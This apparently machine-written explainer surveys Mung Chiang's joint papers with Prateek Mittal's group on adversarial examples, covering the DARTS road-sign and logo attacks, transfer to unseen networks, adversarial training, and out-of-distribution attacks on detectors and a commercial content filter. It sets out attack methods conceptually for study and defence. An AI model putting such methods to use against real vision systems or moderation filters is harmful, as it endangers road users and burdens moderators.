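# Mung Chiang's papers on adversarial robustness with Prateek Mittal and Vikash Sehwag

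## The authors and the problem of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input, usually a picture, that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person doesn't notice, but an image classifier (a program that assigns each image one of a fixed set of labels) outputs the wrong label.

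Between 2018 and 2022 Mung Chiang, an electrical engineer known mainly for work on communication networks, co-authored three papers on this problem with the group of Prateek Mittal, a security researcher at Princeton University. The first, *DARTS* (2018), by Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, alters logos, blank signs and road signs so that a classifier labels them as other traffic signs. The second tests whether models withstand altered images of things absent from their training data. The third uses images made by generative models to train more robust classifiers. Vikash Sehwag, then a doctoral student at Princeton, is first author of the second and third papers but did not co-author *DARTS*.

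### Who did what

According to Babineau's *Our New President* (2026), Chiang earned three degrees at Stanford, joined the Princeton faculty in 2003 and taught there for nearly 14 years. In 2017 he moved to Purdue University as dean of engineering. He became Purdue's president in January 2023 and Northwestern University's on 1 July 2026. Northwestern's announcement, *Mung Chiang named next president of Northwestern*, lists his research fields as network optimisation, fog networking and the Internet of Things, data pricing and network economics, and social networks, but does not include adversarial examples among them.

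All three papers came out after Chiang moved to Purdue and list it as his affiliation, though *DARTS* prints "Princeton, NJ" below "Purdue University". "Princeton work" therefore fairly describes what Mittal's group did, but not Chiang's post at the time.

Mittal joined Princeton in 2013 and is a professor of electrical and computer engineering there. Princeton University's January 2026 article *Jamieson, Mittal named IEEE Fellows* mostly describes work on internet security, including attacks on the anonymous browsing tool Tor and the closing of an encryption loophole, a fix that now protects over 350 million websites. It also credits Mittal with research on the weaknesses of AI chatbots.

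Sehwag finished a Princeton doctorate in 2023, with both Mittal and Chiang as advisers. dblp, a bibliography of computer science, gives the thesis title as *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative AI*. After a period at Sony AI, Sehwag moved to Google DeepMind, the affiliation printed in November 2025 on Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues' *PropensityBench*, a test of whether language models reach for dangerous tools under pressure. (The first author of that paper is a different Sehwag, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI.)

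The evidence supports only a modest claim about Chiang's own part in the three papers. In this field, the people who did most of the hands-on work are usually listed first and the senior supervisor last. *DARTS* marks its first two authors, Chawin Sitawarin and Arjun Nitin Bhagoji, as equal contributors, and lists Chiang fourth of five and Mittal last. For the 2022 paper, dblp lists Sehwag first of seven, Chiang sixth and Mittal last.

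Princeton University's October 2019 news story *Protecting smart machines from smart attacks* covers the group's work on three threats: corrupting the data a model learns from, altering the inputs of a finished model, and extracting private information about the training data. It calls Mittal "the lead researcher". The story does not quote Chiang and names him only once, near the end, where it explains that Arsalan Mosenia, the third author of *DARTS*, did the research as a postdoc working jointly with Mittal and Chiang.

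The funding fits too. *Rogue Signs* (2018), an earlier abstract of the road-sign work by Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, acknowledges an Intel faculty award and a Young Investigator award from the Office of Naval Research. Princeton lists both kinds of award among Mittal's honours.

Chiang helped supervise at least two of the researchers and co-authored the papers. No public source attributes a particular attack, experiment or proof to him, so *DARTS* should not be called "Chiang's attack". The lack of attribution is weak evidence about how much he contributed, because a supervisor's ideas can seldom be identified in print.

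Chiang doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the papers either. The closest public statement is a speech about AI to Purdue's graduates in May 2023, *Spring 2023 Commencement Remarks*, which mentions neither the papers nor adversarial examples. Chiang told the graduates that a pause in AI research was impractical, asked for "basic guardrails of accountability", and said his worst fear about AI was that it "shrinks individual freedom". These are opinions about regulation and liberty, and one can't infer someone's view of AI risk in general from their having co-authored a paper on misread road signs.

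### How a small change flips a classifier

Attacks of this kind are older than *DARTS*. Sitawarin and colleagues cite, among others, a 2013 paper by Battista Biggio and colleagues on evading classifiers at test time and one from the same year by Christian Szegedy and colleagues on the "intriguing properties" of neural networks. "Evasion attack" is still the usual name for an attack that alters a trained model's input without interfering with its training.

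A very simple classifier can show the mechanism. Its input is a greyscale image of 100 pixels, with each pixel's brightness measured from mid-grey, so that black is −0.5 and white is +0.5. The classifier multiplies each pixel's value by a weight of either +1 or −1 and adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign" and a negative one means "speed limit". Suppose a photograph of a stop sign scores 3.

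The attacker now shifts every pixel by 0.05 against its weight: down where the weight is +1, up where it is −1. Each shift is a twentieth of the range from black to white and lowers the score by 0.05. There are 100 of them, so the score falls by 5:

3 − (100 × 0.05) = −2

The classifier now outputs "speed limit". Any shift above 0.03 per pixel would have done it.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each of the hundred pixels goes up or down by 0.05, most of the shifts cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, a sixth of what is needed to flip the classification. A classifier can therefore cope well with grainy photographs and still fail against an attacker, whose hundred changes all move the score in the same direction.

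A linear classifier is easier to fool when the image has more pixels. The classifier in *DARTS* takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. If a linear classifier with weights of ±1 gave such an image a score of 3, shifting each number by about 0.001 would be enough to change its decision. Neural networks are not linear, but in 2015 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy argued that they behave linearly enough near any given image for the same arithmetic to apply. Researchers have since disputed whether that is the whole explanation.

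An attacker who may change anything can simply replace the picture, so researchers set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. In the example, the attack has an L∞ norm of 0.05 and an L2 norm of √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 could instead change one pixel by 0.5, turning it from mid-grey to white or black, but that would be easy to see and would move the score by only 0.5. Both norms are rough measures of what a person would notice.

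### What the attacker wants, and knows

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks matters for the road-sign classifier because it has 43 labels. With only two, any error would give the attacker the other label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the one the attacker chose. *DARTS* deals only with targeted attacks, on the grounds that they are more realistic for an attacker. Someone who wants a car to brake on a motorway, for example, needs it to detect a stop sign, and a misread speed limit may achieve nothing.

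Sitawarin and colleagues take as their baseline a standard recipe for a targeted attack. Starting from an image x and a chosen label T, the attacker looks for an altered image x̃ that minimises

d(x̃, x) + λ · ℓ(x̃, T)

where x̃ must still be a valid image. The first term is the distance between the two images. The second is the classifier's loss for the label T, a number that shrinks as the classifier grows more confident that the image shows T. The constant λ sets how much distance the attacker will accept for a given gain in confidence. With a neural network nobody can solve this exactly, so the attacker follows the gradient downhill and takes whatever local minimum turns up. There is no fixed budget in this version. The attacker pays for distance instead of having a cap on it.

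The attacker needs the model to compute that gradient. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and weights. Sitawarin and colleagues defend this assumption with a scenario in which someone buys or rents a car of the kind they mean to attack, feeds its classifier many images, records the outputs, and trains a copy that behaves much the same.

In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. *DARTS* uses a strict version in which the attacker cannot even send the model test images and see its outputs. Such an attack is possible because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, a property called transfer. The attacker trains a separate model, makes adversarial examples for it, and hopes they also fool the target.

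The 100-pixel classifier shows why an attack made for one classifier can also fool another. Suppose a second classifier also scores the photograph at 3, and its weights match the first one's on 90 pixels and have the opposite sign on 10. The attack made for the first classifier lowers the second one's score by 0.05 for each of the 90 matching pixels and raises it by 0.05 for each of the other 10. The score falls by 4 to −1, so the second classifier fails too. With 80 matching weights the score would fall to exactly zero, and with 50 the attack would have no effect. Two networks that learned the same task from similar data tend to have a good deal in common, so keeping a model secret may not protect it.

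The starting image matters as well. In-distribution inputs are the kind the model was trained on, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). Sehwag gave an example on a Princeton podcast, Nathans's *How artificial intelligence can be turned against us*: for a model trained only on pictures of cats and dogs, an image of any other object is OOD. Such a model has no label for "neither", so it will output "cat" or "dog" for a picture of a teapot, and a road-sign classifier will likewise pick a road sign for a restaurant logo, though often with low confidence. Most earlier attacks started from in-distribution images. An OOD adversarial example starts from an OOD image, such as a logo that the attacker alters until the classifier labels it a stop sign.

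Mittal told Nathans that he knew of no accident that an adversary had caused this way, though researchers at the security company McAfee had recently caused real vehicles with autopilot features to misread a 35 mph sign as 85 mph.

### Training against the attack

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made during training, so that it learns to classify them correctly. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done their worst to each image:

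minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y its correct label, f the classifier and δ the attacker's change, which must stay within the budget ε. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training.

In the 100-pixel classifier, suppose 30 of the pixels supply the whole score of 3, at 0.1 each, and the other 70 are mid-grey and supply nothing. The attacker can still change those 70 to lower the score. If training sets their weights to zero, the score stays at 3 and the attacker can lower it by only 30 × 0.05 = 1.5, so the classifier still outputs "stop sign". But those 70 pixels may have helped with other photographs, and adversarially trained models do often lose some accuracy on ordinary images.

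For a neural network, the inner maximum cannot be solved exactly either, so the trainer runs an attack and uses the result. The fast gradient sign method, from the 2015 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, needs the least computation. In one step, it computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x; θ), y))

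On the linear classifier, this is exactly the attack described above, and no attack within the same L∞ budget does better, because the best direction is the same wherever the image moves. A neural network's loss surface is curved, so the direction that was right at the start may be wrong halfway along, and a single large step will miss the worst point.

Projected gradient descent takes many short steps instead. After each step it recomputes the gradient, and if the total change exceeds the budget, it moves the image back to the nearest point within it. (For a targeted attack, both methods step in the opposite direction, to lower the loss for the chosen label.) The repeated steps usually find much stronger attacks but require more computation. Ten steps need ten gradient computations per image in each training pass over the data.

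A model trained only against one-step attacks can learn to resist them but remain vulnerable to iterated ones, so a robustness figure means little unless the reader knows which attacks the model was trained and tested against. Defences can also weaken privacy. The Princeton news story reports that work led by Liwei Song, another of Mittal's students, found that defences against evasion can make it easier to work out whether a given person's data was in the training set.

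### The joint papers

- **January 2018:** *Rogue Signs*, a short abstract by Sitawarin, Bhagoji, Mosenia, Mittal and Chiang. It introduced the attack that starts from logos and blank signs, and the group presented it that May at an IEEE workshop on deep learning and security in San Francisco.
- **February 2018:** *DARTS*, the full paper, by the same five people. It adds black-box attacks, tests against adversarial training, and a printed sign that changes with the viewing angle.
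- **2019:** *Analyzing the Robustness of Open-World Machine Learning*, with Sehwag as first author and Chiang and Mittal among the co-authors, at the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security. It turns to OOD adversarial examples in general and to the detectors meant to reject unfamiliar inputs.
- **2022:** *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, by Sehwag, Saeed Mahloujifar, Tinashe Handina, Sihui Dai, Chong Xiang, Chiang and Mittal, at the International Conference on Learning Representations. Its method, PORT, adds synthetic images to robust training.

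## Traffic signs that deceive a classifier

The standard targeted attack works on image files, but it usually fails when the result is printed and put beside a road, because the camera sees it from changing angles and distances and in varying light. *DARTS* describes altered signs meant to still fool a classifier under these conditions, including some made from things that aren't traffic signs.

### The system and the signs

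Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a system they built themselves rather than a real car's software. Its detector smooths each video frame, extracts the edges and finds circles with the Hough transform, a standard method that counts how many edge points lie on each possible circle. The system then crops each circle, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and passes it to a small neural network with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. They trained the network on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains 51,839 images of 43 sign types, and it labels 98.5% of validation images correctly.

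The detector finds anything round, so logos reach the network too. This is normally harmless because the network's confidence is low, its label changes from frame to frame as the angle shifts, and the system discards any label below a confidence threshold. An attacker therefore has to make the network give the same label with high confidence in frame after frame. In an example from *Rogue Signs*, the network labelled an unaltered logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, and the system rejected it. After Sitawarin and colleagues altered the logo, the network labelled it "stop" with a confidence of 1.0.

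The team altered 22 high-resolution images of real traffic signs so that the network would classify each as a different sign. They also altered seven well-known logos, and in both cases kept the changes as faint as possible. In addition, they made "custom signs" from blank orange, white or blue discs. The attacker picks a shape, such as a heart, a star or the words "Hello, World!", and the attack can fill it with any colours but must leave the rest of the disc unchanged. The result would look something like graffiti to a passer-by.

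### A change that survives the road

For each starting image x and target label T, the attack looks for the change δ that minimises

c · (1/B) · Σᵢ F(τᵢ(x + M·δ)) + max(‖δ‖, L)

M is a mask, equal to one on the sign and zero on the background, which keeps the change on the sign. Each τᵢ is a random change of viewing angle, brightness and size, and the main experiments on real signs used B = 128 of them. The first term is therefore an average over 128 simulated photographs of the same altered sign. F measures how far the network is from the attacker's label in one of them:

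F = max(highest score of any other label − score of T, −K)

The scores are the network's raw outputs, before it converts them into confidences. If "stop" is the target and scores 12 while the best other label scores 9, F is 9 − 12 = −3. The attack keeps lowering F until it reaches −K. K is set at 100, a very wide margin, so that the target label can still win if printing and filming take away some of its lead.

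The second term penalises the size of the change, which the team mostly measured with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values. Changes smaller than L receive the same penalty as a change of size L, so making them fainter doesn't reduce it. This helps because very faint changes disappear in print. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. For custom signs, the team chose c and L so large that the penalty has little effect, and only the mask limits the change.

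Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced this averaging in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) and named it expectation over transformation. They used it to design a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints, and a 3D-printed baseball that it labelled an espresso in 59 of 100.

The team also ran the *DARTS* attack on real signs without random changes of angle and brightness, which shows how much the averaging contributes. In that version, 31.89% of the altered images got the target label as plain files, but only 6.26% did under simulated road conditions, which applied ten random combinations of angle, brightness and size to each image. When the attack included the random changes, the figures were 54.34% and 36.65%. Some of the gain may come from the perturbations themselves, which were about 18% larger on average.

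### Results on screen

Altered logos were misclassified as the intended traffic sign more often than altered real signs were. The team made 140 altered logos, 20 from each original, each aimed at a randomly chosen sign type. As digital files, 120 of the logos (85.71%) succeeded, compared with 54.34% of the real signs. Under simulated conditions, the success rates were 65.07% for logos and 36.65% for real signs. Custom signs also succeeded less often than logos. Logos may have worked better than real signs because a real sign already gives the network strong evidence for its own label, which the attack has to overcome, while a logo gives only weak evidence for any label.

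*Rogue Signs* lists a much higher digital success rate, 99.07%, among its main results without mentioning there that it comes from altered traffic signs and not from logos or blank discs. The altered signs were also small images from the benchmark's test set. Sitawarin and colleagues say in *DARTS* that such figures aren't comparable with the high-resolution ones, because the attack isn't confined to the mask and the change doesn't have to survive being enlarged for printing and shrunk again for the network.

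### The drive-by test

For the road test, the team picked two altered signs of each kind that had done well in simulation, printed them as posters 76 cm across and fixed them to a pole. A car with a camera behind the windscreen drove towards each from about 25 metres away at about 16 km/h. The success rate is the proportion of frames with a detected sign in which the network gave the target label. Averaged over three runs, it was 92.82% for real signs, 52.50% for logos and 96.51% for custom signs.

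These percentages rest on a small sample. At 16 km/h, the car covers 25 metres in 5.6 seconds. The camera took 30 frames a second and the system read every fifth one, so each run gave at most about 34 readings. Two signs with three runs each give about 200 readings for each kind of attack, and fewer where the detector missed the sign. Successive readings of the same poster from the same car are also far from independent. The test shows that certain printed signs can fool this system very reliably, but not how often a newly made sign would. The simulated results are a better guide to that because they cover many more signs.

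*DARTS* claims success rates "in excess of 90%" on the road for attacks starting from either traffic signs or other images. The claim holds for the real and custom signs but not for logos. *Rogue Signs* claims over 95%, but its own figure for logos is 56.60%. The team suggests that one logo had a harder target label, and that the real signs may have done well because the attack only had to turn one speed limit into another. Two signs of each kind are too few to tell whether either explanation is right.

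Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues were attacking road signs at the same time. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their classifier labelled it "speed limit 45" in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. A printed poster covering the whole sign succeeded in every frame. Their car started about 76 metres away and reached speeds of up to 32 km/h, which made their road test harder in that respect than the one in *DARTS*. But they cropped the sign out of each frame by hand. When they varied the crop at random, the stickers' success rate against the same classifier averaged 70%. *DARTS* left the cropping to its detector, which added another step at which the attack could fail. The *DARTS* attack also needs only one image of the starting sign, while Eykholt and colleagues used many photographs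 taken under different conditions.

### An unfamiliar network

Eykholt and colleagues attacked only networks they had full access to. *DARTS* also tested its signs, unchanged, on a second network with a different architecture.

| Starting image | Success on second network, as files | Success on second network, drive-by, best sign only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real signs | 7.14% | 96.68% |
| Logos | 14.28% | 32.73% |
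| Custom signs | 3.33% | 97.71% |

The two columns don't contradict each other because they measure different things. The digital figures cover every altered image the team made, including those that failed on the first network. Each drive-by figure describes one poster, the best of its kind, from a pair already selected for doing well. So a few altered signs transfer almost perfectly and most don't transfer at all. This is still a threat, since an attacker needs only one good sign, but an attacker with no access to the target can't easily tell which sign will work.

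Sitawarin and colleagues go too far in concluding that attacks of this kind need no knowledge of the system. Both networks learned from the same images, and the researchers say they implicitly assume the attacker has the training data.

### How well adversarial training worked

The team also retrained the first network with one-step adversarial training, using an L∞ budget of 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1. They couldn't train against their own attack because each example took about a minute to make. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by about two percentage points, to 96.37%. The attack's digital success rate fell from 54.34% to 2.53% for real signs and from 85.71% to 11.42% for logos. For custom signs, the rate was 6.67% after retraining.

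After the retraining, attacks using logos succeeded three to four times as often as those using real signs, and *DARTS* presents this as a weakness of the defence. But logo attacks had already been 1.6 times as successful before the retraining. The defence worked well against both, removing 87% of the successes for logos and 95% for real signs. A somewhat weaker effect on logos is what one would expect, since the network's adversarial training examples all began as traffic signs. The group's 2019 paper studies this problem in general.

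On the small test-set images, however, where the attack involves no mask or enlargement, altered signs still fooled the retrained network 36.35% of the time. The 2.53% therefore partly reflects how hard it is to make a printable attack, not just the strength of the defence. The team also tried training against many-step attacks, but this either failed to converge or produced a network that resisted the altered signs less well.

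### Signs that change with the viewing angle

The last attack in *DARTS* uses lenticular printing, the technique behind postcards that flip between two pictures when tilted. A ribbed sheet of tiny lenses covers narrow strips of both pictures and shows one set of strips or the other depending on the viewing angle. A car's camera is at a different height from the driver's eyes, so a lenticular sign could in principle show the driver one sign and the camera another. The attack doesn't exploit the classifier, which would correctly label the sign shown to the camera, so adversarial training would not help.

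The evidence is thin because the team tested only three such signs, and none on a road. They stuck the signs to an indoor surface and photographed them with a phone from 1.9 metres away at three heights. The system labelled each sign according to the picture visible from that height. With the lens they used, two viewpoints must differ by at least 12.5 degrees to get different pictures, which is easy at 1.9 metres. On a road, two viewpoints a metre apart in height differ by only about 2 degrees when the sign is 25 metres away. They reach 12.5 degrees only when the car is within about 4.5 metres, so driver and camera would see the same picture for nearly the whole approach.

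### Tests on production cars

The closest thing to a test of *DARTS* on a real car is *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019), by engineers at Harman International, a supplier of car electronics. They modified the *DARTS* method in several ways. They drew new random transformations at every step, whereas *DARTS* fixes a set at the start, and they restricted the changes to shades of grey so that a speed-limit sign would look worn or sun-damaged.

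Morgulis and colleagues had no access to the car's software, and at first expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer. To avoid printing hundreds of failures, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, filmed them from different positions and ran the pictures through a separate classifier. About 100 passed, and from these they chose by hand which to print. On a test track in the Negev desert, at 30 to 70 km/h, around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car on almost every lap. That 40% includes signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute. The experiment shows that an improved version of the *DARTS* approach can work on a commercial system, but only for altered speed limits and after heavy selection. They did not try logos, custom signs or lenticular signs.

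*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, found much less success with similar attacks. It tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 against three published attacks that hide a sign from the system, including a version of the sticker attack but not *DARTS*. Only 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack worked (6.67%), whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs.

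One likely cause is that three of the four cars, after detecting a sign for one second, stored it for at least a minute, until they had driven past the place where it had stood. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while a fake sign has to succeed only once. If there are ten such moments, and an attack has an independent 50% chance of success at each, a hiding attack succeeds with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and a fake sign with a probability of about 99.9%.

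A logo that a car mistakes for a stop sign is a fake sign, so the 52.50% that looked like a failure in the drive-by test might be enough on a car with this kind of memory. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues didn't test logos on the cars, and a commercial detector might ignore them. They point out that the result for a real sign altered to look like a different one would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one, which they leave open.

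Among attacks on commercial equipment, the closest to the logo attack is *bAdvertisement* (2022), which hid a speed limit in a printed lottery advertisement by changing one of the winning numbers from 35 to 30. It reports that the Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance camera, mistook such hidden signs for real ones. Like *Rogue Signs*, it uses an innocent advertisement, but the number is plainly legible and there is no optimised perturbation.

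In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) attacked 12 sign classifiers at distances of up to 20 metres using near-infrared light, which cameras register but people can't see. They report high success rates. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a defence against the sticker method on a real 35 mph sign. Four networks labelled the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 with the new training.

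### How realistic the attacker is

Kevin Eykholt, the first author of the sticker paper, later criticised the assumptions behind such work in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). He and his colleagues argue that the field accepts attacks that rest on generous assumptions but demands near-perfect defences. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and 4 on defences at two major security conferences in 2023. They object to assuming that an attacker has somehow gained "extremely privileged access" to a model, and cite Eykholt's own sign attack as an example. They don't discuss *DARTS*, but its white-box attack makes the same assumption.

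*DARTS* defends that assumption with a scenario in which the attacker rents a car and copies its classifier, which takes many queries. Eykholt and Ahmed's group think defenders should watch for this probing, because attacks tend to send many nearly identical queries. In a test on small photographs of everyday objects, a monitor that looked for such queries detected 93 of 100 attempts to attack an adversarially trained classifier. Without the monitor, every attempt had succeeded. Monitoring would be harder in cars. Someone who has the car to themselves can query the classifier unobserved unless the car reports to its manufacturer, and an attacker can also train a copy on ordinary images that the monitor would not flag.

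Chawin Sitawarin, a co-first author of *DARTS*, reached a similar view of defences in a Berkeley doctoral dissertation, *New Perspectives on Adversarially Robust Machine Learning Systems* (2024). The dissertation argues that more robust models are necessary but not sufficient for a secure system. It proposes training a model specifically to resist attacks that transfer from publicly available models, and leaving other kinds of attack to the surrounding system's defences.

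## Attacks that start from unfamiliar images

The road-sign system in *DARTS* had only a confidence threshold for rejecting logos and other unfamiliar images. By 2019 other researchers had built more elaborate out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, but they had tested them on unaltered images. Most attacks still started from familiar images. In *Analyzing the robustness of open-world machine learning*, Sehwag, Sitawarin and colleagues (2019) attacked the detectors with altered unfamiliar images and found the detectors "easily evaded".

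The abstract of this paper, published in November 2019, gives no numbers. The numbers here come from a preprint released that May, *Better the Devil you Know*, by Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), and may differ from those in the final paper.

### Why a confidence check fails

Many OOD detectors rely on classifiers' tendency to be less confident about unfamiliar images. In an example from the preprint, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 0.99 on familiar images and 0.53 on unfamiliar ones. Its mean confidence was 1.00 on unfamiliar images altered to be classified as "cat".

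For example, suppose a classifier has three labels and gives an unfamiliar image the raw scores 2, 1 and 1. To get its confidence in a label, the classifier raises e to the power of that label's score and divides by the total for all three, which gives 58% for the top label. A detector that requires 90% confidence rejects the image. An attacker who wants the third label then alters the image until the scores are 2, 1 and 6. The confidence in that label is now 98%, so the detector accepts the image, although the attacker did nothing specifically to evade it.

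ODIN, one of the two detectors in the preprint, divides the raw scores by 1,000 before converting them to confidences. This makes all the confidences nearly equal, and their ranking then depends almost entirely on how far each image's top score exceeds its average score. ODIN also changes each image slightly in the direction that raises confidence, because familiar images usually gain more from this than unfamiliar ones. But the attack also raises the top score's lead over the average, from 0.67 to 3 in the example.

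The other detector, the confidence-calibrated classifier, changes the network's training instead. A generative model produces synthetic images near the boundaries between classes, and the network learns to spread its confidence evenly over the labels for these images.

### Results against the detectors

Sehwag and colleagues used 11 networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). For each training dataset, they took unfamiliar images from five sources: the other two datasets, a photograph collection called VOC12, 10,000 photographs from a random image service, and 10,000 images of random noise. All the attacks were targeted, mostly at a randomly chosen label, and used projected gradient descent for at least 100 steps.

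They set both detectors to accept 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 images. Before any attack, ODIN caught more than 78% of the images from each unfamiliar source. At ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, it missed 68.8% of attacked ImageNet images, and at ε = 16 it missed 97.4%. With the same network, ODIN missed only 4.2% of attacked noise images at ε = 16, but with a different network it missed nearly all of them.

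The confidence-calibrated classifier did better, missing at most 47.5% of attacked images from any source. It had missed 16.5% of ImageNet images before the attack. The 47.5% probably understates its weakness, because the miss rate stayed well below 100% even when the team put no limit on the changes. With no limit, an attacker could turn the image into a real CIFAR-10 photograph, which the detector accepts 95% of the time. So the attack must have failed to find changes that would have worked, and the team suspects that the network's gradients gave it too little information.

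### Results against robust training

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, attacks reached a target success rate of 100% from both familiar and unfamiliar images. The starting image mattered only when the network had a defence. After adversarial training at ε = 8, attacks of the same size succeeded on 22.9% of familiar images, compared with 44.9% for ImageNet, 54.9% for VOC12 and 87.9% for noise. The "up to 4×" figure in the preprint's abstract comes from the noise images. Attacks that started from unfamiliar photographs succeeded about 2 to 2.4 times as often as those that started from familiar images.

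Only 5.1% of handwritten digits reached the target label on the same network, far fewer than the familiar images, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't make an image a good starting point. Attacks aimed at the label the network had the least confidence in also mostly failed, succeeding at most 12.2% of the time from any source. With a larger budget of ε = 16, these attacks succeeded on about half to three-quarters of the photographs and all of the noise images.

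The contrast was much larger on an adversarially trained digit classifier, where target success rose from 1.5% for digits to 99.3% for VOC12 photographs. Even attacks aimed at the least likely label succeeded more than 90% of the time from unfamiliar images. This is probably because the digits consist almost entirely of black and white pixels. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which isn't enough to move a black pixel past mid-grey, so a network can resist by treating all dark greys as black. Photographs contain many mid-grey pixels, which the same change can turn from dark to light.

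Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, so the team also tested a provable defence by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. For each training image, this method calculates an outer bound on everything the network could output if no pixel changed by more than ε, and training reduces the worst loss within that bound. If the correct label scores highest everywhere within the bound, no attack limited to changes of ε per pixel can succeed on that image.

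On CIFAR-10, starting attacks from noise instead of familiar images raised target success against this defence from 15.1% to 29.1%. This is weak evidence about the guarantee, because the training covered changes only up to ε = 2 and the attack used ε = 8, a size at which even familiar images had no guarantee. Sehwag and colleagues trained at ε = 2 because a network trained at ε = 8 classified only 27.1% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 66.2% at ε = 2.

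The digit classifier gives a fairer test, since training and attack both used a budget of 0.1. The attack produced its target label 0.6% of the time when it started from digits and 72.1% of the time when it started from ImageNet photographs. This didn't break the guarantee either, because the guarantee is that an image keeps its correct label, and a photograph of a dog has no correct label among the ten digits. The team argues that the principle behind the defence is not robust to OOD adversarial examples. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that training a network to be stable around digits doesn't make it stable around other images.

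### When misreading noise does harm

An attacker who can submit any image gains little from noise that a classifier labels "cat", because a photograph of a cat would work just as well. The attack matters when the attacker can't use the real thing. An altered logo is useful beside a road because people see an advertisement, whereas a fake stop sign might attract attention.

The preprint's other practical case is a content filter sold by Clarifai, which gives each image a confidence score for "safe", "suggestive", "explicit", "gore" and "drugs". The team took 30 harmless images: ten handwritten digits, ten pictures of clothing and ten images of noise. They could see only the scores, so they estimated the gradient by changing groups of pixels and comparing the scores. They got every image labelled as each of the four objectionable classes, with about 3,000 queries on average and a mean confidence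 of 0.7.

They are concerned that an attacker could flood a service with harmless uploads that human moderators would have to check. Something similar has happened by accident. Software that London's Metropolitan Police were testing to detect nudity in photographs reportedly kept flagging pictures of deserts. An attacker could use noise as well as any other harmless image, so misclassifying it is a real security failure. An attacker could also waste moderators' time with pictures that break the rules, but the service would then have good reason to close the accounts.

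Thirty images are a small sample, though, and the attack needs about 3,000 queries for each one. At that rate, 10,000 images would take 30 million queries, which the company could notice or charge for. The preprint also has no results on getting objectionable pictures labelled "safe", which would probably do more damage.

### A class for everything else

The group's proposed defence gives the classifier an extra "background" label for unfamiliar images and applies adversarial training to both kinds of image. The loss is

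α · L(familiar image, its label) + (1 − α) · L(unfamiliar image, "background")

where L is the loss used in adversarial training and α sets the balance between the two terms. The team added 5,000 unfamiliar images to the CIFAR-10 training set, the same number as in each of the ten real classes. The table gives the target success rate at ε = 8 for attacks from four sources, depending on which unfamiliar images the network had trained on. An attack counts as successful only if it gets the chosen CIFAR-10 label, so an image labelled "background" is a failure for the attacker.

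| Unfamiliar images in training | ImageNet | VOC12 | Internet photographs | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.9% | 54.9% | 46.3% | 88.6% |
| MNIST digits | 42.9% | 51.2% | 45.4% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | 7.4% | 36.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| VOC12 | 15.8% | 32.2% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Internet photographs | 39.1% | 54.5% | 0.9% | 42.3% |
| All four | 8.6% | 31.6% | 1.3% | 0% |

Training on ImageNet images cut the success rate of attacks that start from ImageNet images from 44.9% to 7.4%. It also stopped every attack that started from noise, which the network had never seen in training. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by at most 1% with one extra dataset and 3.1% with all four, and robustness to attacks on familiar images hardly changed.

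The protection carried over unevenly to other kinds of image. Training on digits gave almost no protection against attacks that started from photographs. Training on internet photographs protected very well against attacks from the same collection, of which only 0.9% succeeded, but hardly at all against attacks from VOC12. The 0.9% may partly reflect repeated pictures. The preprint describes 10,000 random draws from the image service, but a later paper by the group describes the collection as 1,000 distinct images, so the network may have trained on some of the test pictures. The defence was also weaker against larger perturbations. At ε = 16, attacks from VOC12 succeeded 80.2% of the time even against the network trained on all four datasets.

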